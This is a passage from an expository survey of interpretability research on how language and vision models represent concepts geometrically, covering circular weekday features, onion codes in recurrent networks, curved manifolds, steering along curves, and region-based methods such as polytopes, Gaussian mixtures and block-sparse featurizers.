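| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | −0.22 |

A single direction can't represent position in the weekly cycle. On the Monday direction, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Turning the direction 13 degrees towards Tuesday gives all seven days different scores, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. If the circle also represents the hours between the days, every direction gives the same score to two different moments of the week.

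A half-space can still pick out any single day. On the Tuesday direction, Tuesday scores 1 and no other day scores above 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates it, just as a half-space isolated the medium shirt once the three shirts lay on a parabola. A researcher who trains a separate linear probe for each day will therefore get seven accurate probes and may never notice the circle. A half-space in this plane can also pick out any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday together.

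The days in GPT-2 differ in strength as well as angle, so Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as a cone. A Tuesday at half strength scores 0.5 on the Tuesday direction and falls below the threshold. But if a third coordinate *z* records the strength, the rule "Tuesday score − 0.8*z* ≥ 0" works at every strength and still defines a half-space.

### Changing the day inside the model

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering 49 combinations of a weekday and a number and 144 combinations of a month and a number. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but can't use them for this task, since it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

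The researchers then edited the activation for the starting day. They reduced the activations to the five dimensions in which they varied most, fitted a linear map from these to a circle, and moved the point from, say, Monday to Thursday. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average, so that the model could not recover the original day from it. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday.

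A linear map from five dimensions could bring many arrangements of seven points, one for each day, fairly close to a circle. A second test is less open to this objection because it used the plane that the sparse autoencoder found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. After an edit in that plane, the log-odds favoured the new answer over the original by 2.01 on average, or about 7 to 1. Edits using the circle fitted directly to layer 8 did slightly better, at 2.58. But when the researchers applied both methods to layer 6, the log-odds favoured the new answer by 2.32 after edits in the autoencoder's plane, while edits using the fitted circle left the two answers about equally likely.

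They also tried points across the plane, inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answers depended mainly on the point's angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

### Linear need not mean one-dimensional

The first version of the paper had the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the earlier work on superposition, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition of a linear representation had run two claims together. One was that every feature is one-dimensional. The other was that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

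- Features combine by addition. A French text about Tuesday has the vector for French plus the vector for Tuesday.
- Scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity and not its meaning. Twice the vector for Tuesday still means Tuesday.

Olah considered the second claim much more important. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability research can continue with small changes, but if features don't add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights. Features on the weekday circle can still add and scale. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin that works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature for one moment of the week. Successful probes and steering vectors for "Tuesday" therefore remain evidence for linearity in this sense.

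One could then describe the circle as a collection of separate rays. Olah suggested that continuity would favour treating it as one feature, for instance if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. In a similar test on a late layer of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day was closer to the day before, and "very late" was closer to the day after. They also accepted Olah's distinction and added "One-Dimensionally" to their paper's title. So the circles refute the claim that each concept is a single direction, but not the claim that activations are sums of features.

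### When size carries the position

Small recurrent networks are a clearer exception. They read one token at a time and store their memory in a single list of numbers. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. With 30 possible tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each token at each position would require 270 directions, but the smallest networks' lists had only 48 or 64 numbers. These networks used the same direction for a token at every position and represented the position by the size of the vector.

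Suppose that token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

(1, 0) + 0.1 (0, 1) + 0.01 (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The first coordinate is the largest, so the first token is A. Subtracting A leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting 0.1 times B leaves (0.01, 0), so the third token is A again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

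No half-space in this example contains exactly the sequences with B in second place. The second coordinate is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 for those sequences, and 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 for the others. The two coordinates add up to 1.11, so all eight sequences lie on one line, and the ones with B in second place occupy two separate stretches of it. The code also breaks Olah's second requirement, because multiplying a token's vector by ten changes the position it encodes.

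The researchers tried to identify the code in the trained networks by replacing one token in memory with another and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. One kind of edit was based on the assumption that each position has its own subspace, and another on the assumption that each pair of neighbouring positions does. The onion edit added the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded at each memory size.

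| Type of edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion edit also worked in large networks that stored tokens in separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show how a network stores tokens. The evidence that the small networks used onions is that both kinds of linear edit failed in them. Linear and ordinary nonlinear probes also failed to recover the whole sequence at once from the networks with 64 numbers. Decoding worked only when it removed one token at a time.

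This is a narrow counterexample to the strong form of the linear hypothesis. The code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, and it was the only solution in the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that larger models could use a similar code when they need to save space, but they did not test transformers.

### Why a model would bend a line

The circle of weekdays reflects a real cycle, but years also lie on a curve, even though they do not repeat and a straight line would seem to be enough. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. The next layer starts with dot products, so what it can calculate directly from a value *z* depends on how the model stores *z*. If *z* lies along a line, a dot product can yield only multiples of *z*, perhaps plus a constant. If the model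 also stores *z*², a dot product can detect values near 2, as it did with the three shirts. With more dimensions, the model can store more functions of *z*, and the values then lie on a curve that bends through all those dimensions. This would make curves useful, but it does not prove that training produces them.

A representation manifold is a curve or curved surface along which a value changes smoothly. Modell and colleagues asked what distances on such a manifold mean. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that nearby values have nearby vectors and that different values have different vectors, so a cycle of values becomes a loop and a range becomes a curve with two ends. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine between their vectors depends only on the distance *D* between the values,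 with cosine ≈ 1 − cD² for some positive constant *c*.

For two vectors *u* and *v* of length one, |u − v|² is 2 minus twice their cosine, so

|u − v| ≈ √(2c) D

The length of each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the change in the value, and so is the total length of many steps. This does not hold for straight-line distances. On the weekday circle, the path from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the path from Monday to Tuesday, but the straight-line distance is only 2.2 times as long.

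In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances between them did not match the number of years, but they fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, once the researchers used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Dates in an OpenAI text embedding model fitted a yearly cycle with a correlation of 0.97 without rescaling, but only after the researchers had reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions. The other dimensions often had a clear structure too, which the theory does not explain.

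### How Claude breaks a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how a model uses a curve in activation space throughout a calculation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, determines where to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model must count the characters since the last line break, although it receives only tokens, which vary in length. It must also infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit.

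After the first layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe can still read the count from such a curve, just as height tells you how far you have climbed a spiral staircase. When they replaced only the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

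The curve helps with comparing two counts. If counts lay on a line, the dot product of two counts would be their product, which is largest when both are large and not when they are equal. On a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they match. The real curve is more complicated, but a circle with 2 degrees per character shows the idea. If *c* is the number of characters so far and *w* is the line width, turning the first by 10 degrees gives the dot product

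cos(2c + 10 − 2w)

This is largest when *w* − *c* is 5, so a large value indicates that five characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare tokens, rotate one of the curves this way. Different heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the space left.

The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The calculation uses several curves but ends with a half-space, because a flat boundary in those subspaces separates words that fit from words that don't.

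Sparse autoencoder features also describe the same curve. Ten features covered the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two were active at once. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that openly available models have similar features, and that automatically generated labels often miss the features' role in counting.

### How autoencoders break up a curve

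Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this splitting in general. They start from a model in which an activation is a sum of points on different manifolds:

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, such as "Tuesday" on the circle of weekdays, and fᵢ converts that position into a vector. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a single ray, the formula becomes the familiar sum of directions. The researchers use the formula to define what it would mean for an autoencoder to recover a manifold, and they do not claim that trained networks follow it exactly.

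To see the options, suppose that the weekday circle sits above the origin, with each day at (cos θ, sin θ, 1). An autoencoder, which can only add positive amounts of its directions, could represent the circle in three ways:

- Capture: three directions that surround the circle rebuild every day, and all three are active each time.
- Shattering: seven directions stand for one day each and are never active together.
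- Dilution: many overlapping directions share the circle. Several are active for each day, but no small group can rebuild all seven days.

Shattering needs more directions in total than capture but fewer active at once, so a penalty on active directions favours shattering when enough directions are available.

Bhalla and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for learned directions to capture a manifold. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions, *k* of the learned directions span that space, and the cosine between any two learned directions is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal decoder will then use only those *k* directions. The limit is 0.2 for three dimensions and would be about 0.09 for the six-dimensional curve of character counts. Directions packed closely around a curve do not meet this condition. The proof also assumes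 an ideal decoder, whereas a real autoencoder chooses its active directions with one quick calculation.

The researchers first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four directions could be active at once. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they spread them across too many directions.

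The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and examined how these represented ages, temperatures, colours, days and other values. On average they found dilution, meaning that reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more directions for each manifold, and levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the manifold's dimension. For calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade, so a researcher could not discover the model's timeline from any one of these features.

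To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature *i* is active and to −1 when it isn't, then fitted the Ising model, a formula that physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features *i* and *j*. Capture should produce positive links within a group, because its features are active together, while shattering should produce strongly negative links, because only one feature is active at a time. Either pattern reveals a group, and dilution produces a mixture of the two.

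In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did so too, but the cosine between learned directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. Nine features are a small sample, but the result makes sense because directions that capture a manifold can be perpendicular to one another, so similar directions are an unreliable sign that features belong together. Without labels, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and suggested a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. The researchers regard it as a workaround until there are tools that look for manifolds directly.

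### Steering along the curve

If values lie on a curve, a straight steering path between two of them leaves the curve. On a weekday circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for about 29% of the straight path, compared with two thirds of the arc, and that part of the straight path is near the centre, where the signal is weak.

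*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared moving activations along a curve with moving them along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each answer, the researchers averaged the activations in a late layer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, treating each set of probabilities as a point. They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the activation curve or a straight line.

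In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs. The last two show how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, so lower values are better.

| Task | Distance along curve | Straight distance | Steering along curve | Straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
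| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved the model's answer smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering in a straight line made the answer jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

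Part of this result follows from the method. The fitted curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should be expected to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" along the way. Both routes also start and end at the same points, so the comparison is of little use to someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday.

A reverse test by Wurgaft and colleagues involves less circular reasoning. They started from a smooth path of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the activation curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than straight lines were, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters, but only 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

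Two further experiments tested structures other than familiar sequences. In one, each word stood for a square on a five-by-five grid, and the model read a long series of words generated by a random walk on that grid. Its activations formed a curved surface, and steering along the surface could change the horizontal position while leaving the vertical position almost unchanged. In the other, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

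In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the order of the values in advance to fit the curve. They have not tried the method on concepts such as refusal or flattery, where nobody knows the right shape. The results count against using one fixed steering vector for a value that lies on a curve. They do not contradict linearity in Olah's sense, since each step along a curve still adds a vector.

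### The same shape in different places

Two sets of concepts can also form similar shapes without sharing any directions. Suppose four water words lie on a curve in the first two dimensions of a space, and four temperatures lie at matching points on an identical curve in the next two. Every step between water words is then perpendicular to every step between temperatures.

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for such matches in Gemma 2 2B. They made a steering vector for each of 18 water words, such as "icy water", "puddle" and "steam", and for each temperature from −20 to 110 °C. The texts used to make the water vectors contained no temperatures written as numerals, and those used to make the temperature vectors contained no water words. They assigned a temperature to each water word, so that the step from icy water to boiling water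 corresponded to the step from 1 to 100 °C.

They compared 49 such steps. Within each set, they measured the cosine between each pair of steps, then checked whether pairs that were similar for water were also similar for temperatures. At a middle layer, the rank correlation was 0.62. When they shuffled the labels, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time. (The average is above zero because two steps that share an endpoint tend to be similar whatever the labels.) But the average cosine between a water step and its matching temperature step was only 0.07, so the two sets have almost no common direction for "warmer".

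The researchers found similar matches for three metaphors, such as the one that links attacking and defending in war to criticising and justifying in an argument. Two larger models gave consistent results. But only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched clearly above chance. The match between food and ideas in Gemma was fragile. At one layer, it was no longer significant after the researchers removed a single pair whose vectors did not steer the model.

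The temperature vectors were weak at steering, averaging at most 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the water words scored between 1.09 and 1.70. Shuffling the labels also tests only whether the order matters. Any two low-to-high scales with similar curves might match in this way, so comparing the water words with an unrelated scale, such as ages, would show how much of the match depends on temperature. Cowley and colleagues suggest that a shared arrangement lets a model compare distant subjects with little computation, as Claude compares character counts with line widths, but they have not tested whether any model uses it.

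## Dividing activation space into regions, 2022 to 2026

To fit a curve to weekdays or ages, researchers must know in advance which values to look for and in what order. Since 2022, several groups have instead divided a network's activation space into regions first, then asked what each region represents. They variously define a region as a cell between the network's switching boundaries, a set of weighted averages, a Gaussian cloud or a subspace.

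### One linear map per polytope

Many networks consist of units that output zero until a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, and then output the excess. Each unit therefore divides the space of its inputs with a flat boundary, and is on on one side and off on the other. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from these boundaries, which together cut the space into polytopes, flat-sided cells that are each an intersection of half-spaces. No unit switches on or off within a polytope, so the network applies a single linear map plus a constant there.

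Suppose that one unit outputs max(0, x₁ − 1), another outputs max(0, x₂ − 1), and the next layer adds the two.

| Polytope | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | off | off | 0 |
| x₁ > 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 | on | off | x₁ − 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ > 1 | off | on | x₂ − 1 |
| x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1 | on | on | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |

The points (0.6, 0.4), (1.2, 0.8) and (2.4, 1.6) all lie in the same direction from the origin, but the two units turn them into (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (1.4, 0.6), which do not. Scaling up an activation can therefore change its direction in the next layer, and so its meaning, although Olah's account of linearity requires scaling to change only the intensity. In the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. Black and colleagues concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only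 within some range, and expected polytopes to show where that range ends.

Each polytope has a code, a list of ones and zeros that shows which units are on. Two polytopes that share a side differ in one digit, so their linear maps are usually similar. On this view, a concept is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps.

A network has far too many polytopes to list. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ codes, about 10³⁰, and although most never occur, the number of polytopes still grows exponentially with the number of units. The researchers therefore computed codes only for chosen points, such as the activations from real inputs or a grid of points on a flat slice through the space. Many language models, including GPT-2, have units that switch on gradually, so their polytopes have blurred edges and the theory holds only approximately.

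### Do polytopes have single meanings?

One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both dogs' noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues predicted that each of these meanings would occupy its own region. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most of the clusters had one recognisable theme, such as strings of DNA or a particular emotion. Clustering the codes gave similar results, even though they record only whether each unit is on, not how strongly.

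However, the researchers also used a standard method to extract directions from the activations, and these were largely about one thing too. The experiment therefore shows that regions have clearer meanings than single neurons, but not that they have clearer meanings than well-chosen directions. Clustering the activations also doesn't involve polytopes, and any small enough neighbourhood is likely to contain similar inputs.

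A second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The researchers measured density by dividing the number of digits in which two codes differed by the distance between the activations. The prediction held in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in layers closer to the output.

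Black and colleagues also expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. When they shrank an activation towards the origin, it did cross a dense shell of boundaries about halfway there. But when they enlarged it, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. So polytopes show, at most, how small an activation can get before its direction loses its meaning. They were unsure whether this was worth giving up directions that mean the same thing everywhere.

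### Sums of weighted averages

Attention is another reason to expect regions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that splits an image into patches and computes an activation for each. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on these activations. More of the directions were similar to one another than they would expect if the model kept them as close to perpendicular as possible. Within a single image, the activations also changed smoothly across each object, as if the model were blending a few extreme cases. This remained true after the researchers removed the information about each patch's position.

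To explain this, they proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It assumes that activation space contains fixed points called landmarks, which come in groups, such as one for animals and one for colours. A convex mixture of landmarks is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The mixtures of two landmarks fill the segment between them, and those of three fill a triangle. An activation is the sum of one mixture from each of a few groups:

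h = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + A₃z₃ + …

The columns of Aᵢ are the landmarks in group *i*, and zᵢ lists their weights. A patch showing a brown rabbit might combine one mixture close to "rabbit" with another close to "brown". Each group's mixtures fill a convex region, consistent with Gärdenfors's thesis about natural concepts.

The Minkowski sum of two regions is the set of all points formed by adding a point from one region to a point from the other. If colours fill the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and positions fill the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), their Minkowski sum is a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. Every box is a Minkowski sum of segments, one along each axis. In a box embedding, the box represents one concept, but this rectangle contains every activation that the colours and positions can produce together.

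### Why attention would produce such sums

An attention head, one of several that work side by side in a layer, computes a value vector *v* for every token, or here for every patch. It also gives each patch a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

An attention head's output is a convex mixture of value vectors, so it lies within the flat-sided shape whose corners are those vectors. If three patches have scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.987, which puts the output very near one corner. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. The map moves the corners but leaves the weights unchanged, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' transformed shapes.

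This proof is correct, but it covers less than the hypothesis claims. The hypothesis requires landmarks that all images share, but the model computes new value vectors for each image, so the corners change between images. The proof also leaves out the MLP's correction and the earlier activation to which the layer adds both corrections.

Fel and colleagues report three checks on DINOv2, which they describe as preliminary.

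- Straight lines between two activations soon left the area where activations occur, while paths that hopped between neighbouring activations stayed close to it.
- About ten landmarks per image were enough to reconstruct the activations as well as the sparse autoencoder did.
- After clustering, the landmarks formed groups that tended to be active together.

The result for straight lines is odd evidence for this hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain the straight lines between its points. The result fits the hypothesis if different activations draw on different groups, or if they fill only part of the sum, but a simple curve would also produce it. The hopping paths had to stay close to the data because they consist of steps between data points. In the reconstruction test, the landmarks could adapt to each image, whereas the autoencoder used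 one dictionary for all images. That test also used a single group of landmarks, so it did not show that activations are sums of several mixtures.

Final activations do not determine the groups that produced them, because different groups can have the same Minkowski sum. In the rectangle example, replacing the segment of length 2 with two segments of lengths 0.5 and 1.5 along the same axis gives the same rectangle. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the attention weights and the output of each head. If they are right, the landmarks should fall into blocks that match the heads, and the contributions of different heads should add up.

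If their hypothesis is right, steering an activation towards a landmark should have the most effect when the activation reaches it, and going further should take the activation out of the region. The effect of steering with sparse autoencoder features does level off or reverse when researchers push too far. But this could also happen if concepts were directions, because such large activations would never have occurred in training.

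### Gaussian clouds in language models

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied the mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s, to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each region is a Gaussian cloud, as in the word embeddings of Vilnis and McCallum, but fitted to activations that a language model had already produced.

Region *k* has a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ, whose columns are the few directions along which the cloud is stretched. The model assumes that an activation in this region has the form

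x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where *z* is a short list of local coordinates. The spread of the cloud is Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the variance of the noise in each coordinate. If πₖ is the share of activations that come from region *k* and N is the Gaussian density, the density over the whole space is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise and shares to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. One can then assign an activation to regions by calculating how likely it is to have come from each one:

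Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x)

These values add up to 1 over all the regions. Within a region, the best estimate of the local coordinates is

ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For example, a plane might contain two equally common regions, with a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate. Region 1 has its centre at (1, 2) and is stretched horizontally, with W = (2, 0). Region 2 has its centre at (6, 2) and is stretched vertically, with W = (0, 2). Each region has a variance of 5 along its stretched axis and 1 along the other. The activation (4, 2) is 3 units from the centre of region 1 and only 2 from the centre of region 2. But dividing the squared distances by the horizontal variances gives 9/5 = 1.8 for region 1 and 4/1 = 4 for region 2, so region 1 gets a probability of 0.75. The activation's local coordinate in region 1 is 2 × 3 / (1 + 4) = 1.2, so the model reconstructs it as (3.4, 2)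 and treats the remaining 0.6 as noise.

There are two steering rules, one for each part of this description:

- Towards a centre: replace *x* with (1 − α)x + αμ, where α is between 0 and 1.
- Along a region's own directions: replace *x* with x + Wv, where *v* lists the desired changes in the local coordinates.

Steering the point (4, 2) towards the centre of region 2 with α = 0.5 moves it to (5, 2). Using region 2's direction instead, with *v* = 1, moves it to (4, 4). The first rule moves a point no further than the centre, while the second adds a vector, as ordinary steering does.

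### What the clouds contained

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers of each language model. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations, with each region stretched along ten directions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered broad topics such as films and television. Steering towards the centre of the films and television region made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely, while steering along its individual directions did the same for narrower sets, such as "detective", "espionage" and "spy".

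The researchers found that parts that made sense in context made up 96% of the mixtures' reconstructions and 29% of the sparse autoencoders'. The mixtures had an advantage because they describe each activation with one centre and one local offset, while an autoencoder adds up many features, each of which needs its own good description. The paper states that autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in every setting, but its own results show a lower error for the largest mixture at two of the four layers.

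Shafran and colleagues tested whether the regions separate concepts that a model uses. They used a benchmark in which a method must find the part of an activation that carries some fact, so that replacing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. Three tasks concern the continent, country and language of a place, and a fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. Masking, the strong supervised baseline, uses labelled examples to choose which coordinates of the activation to replace. Shafran and colleagues also used masking to choose among the parts of the mixtures, as the benchmark does for autoencoders. They took the scores of all the other methods from the benchmark's paper. The last column shows a supervised method that learns its own subspace.

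| Model | Task | Autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
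| Llama | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures did better than masking in five of the eight cases and better than the autoencoders in all eight. All five wins over masking were on the tasks about places. In a control reported in the paper's appendix, a single factor analyzer, which treats the whole space as one region, scored the same as the mixture on those tasks, so dividing the space does not explain the wins. Dividing it made a large difference only on multiple-choice questions, where one region scored about 35%, and the mixture still did worse than masking on these. The tests also used new mixtures of only 25 to 250 regions, trained on the benchmark's own data, so they provide little evidence about the large mixtures.

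The steering experiments did use the large mixtures. The researchers steered the models towards 250 randomly chosen centres per layer while the models continued the text "I think that", and did the same with 250 autoencoder features. GPT-4o mini rated how well the text matched a description of the region or feature, and how fluent it was. The median combined score was about twice as high for the mixtures as for the autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, though one of Llama's two layers was an exception. The mixtures' text matched the descriptions better but was usually a little less fluent. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

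In this comparison, each method steered towards its own concepts, and a broad topic such as films may be easier to bring up than an obscure autoencoder feature. A smaller test avoids this problem by steering towards the same kind of target in two ways. In one layer of Gemma, moving part of the way to a region's centre scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centre as if it were a direction scored 0.12, so position mattered as well as direction for these regions.

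### Blocks of directions

A mixture of factor analyzers assumes that each activation comes from a single region. This assumption fits poorly if activations combine several concepts. To cover seven weekdays in ten languages, a mixture may need 70 regions, one for each combination. A method that adds contributions together could use one plane for the weekdays and ten directions for the languages.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built such a method at Goodfire. Their block-sparse featurizers work like sparse autoencoders, except that the unit is a block of several directions, which together span a subspace. If D_g contains the directions of block *g* and z_g its coordinates, the reconstruction is

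x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

with only a few blocks active. In two of the three versions, the featurizer keeps a fixed number of blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length, so a block at (3, 4), with length 5, takes priority over one at (4.5, 0). Once a block is active, all its coordinates can vary freely. The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position shows which variety of the concept it is. With one direction per block, the method becomes a kind of sparse autoencoder.

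The researchers tested block-sparse featurizers on artificial activations made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The best-matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape on average, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder and 38% for a mixture of factor analyzers. The mixture's score rose to 88% when the researchers added up its subspaces instead of averaging them. They generated the data by the process that block-sparse featurizers assume, so the results show that the method works when its assumption is true.

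For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks of two to four dimensions described activations to a given accuracy in the fewest bits. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions at once. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas choosing 30 single directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. But larger blocks also require more coordinates. When each block was allowed 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used only two to four.

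Some blocks correspond to measurable quantities. When the researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun, one block's strength varied with the amount of light on every object. In InceptionV1, a single block covered curves of all orientations, which earlier work had divided among many neurons or autoencoder features. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a block for pretzels in an image generator. Moving within this block produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

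They conclude that most concepts in vision models have several dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give reasons to doubt that a block has the same number of dimensions as the concept it represents. In their artificial data, featurizers often split one shape between two blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as shapes. Sometimes featurizers put up to three unrelated straight-line features in one three-dimensional block. Blocks can therefore have fewer or more dimensions than the concepts they should match. A new rule that stops blocks with similar subspaces from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to switch off many blocks at once to remove a concept.

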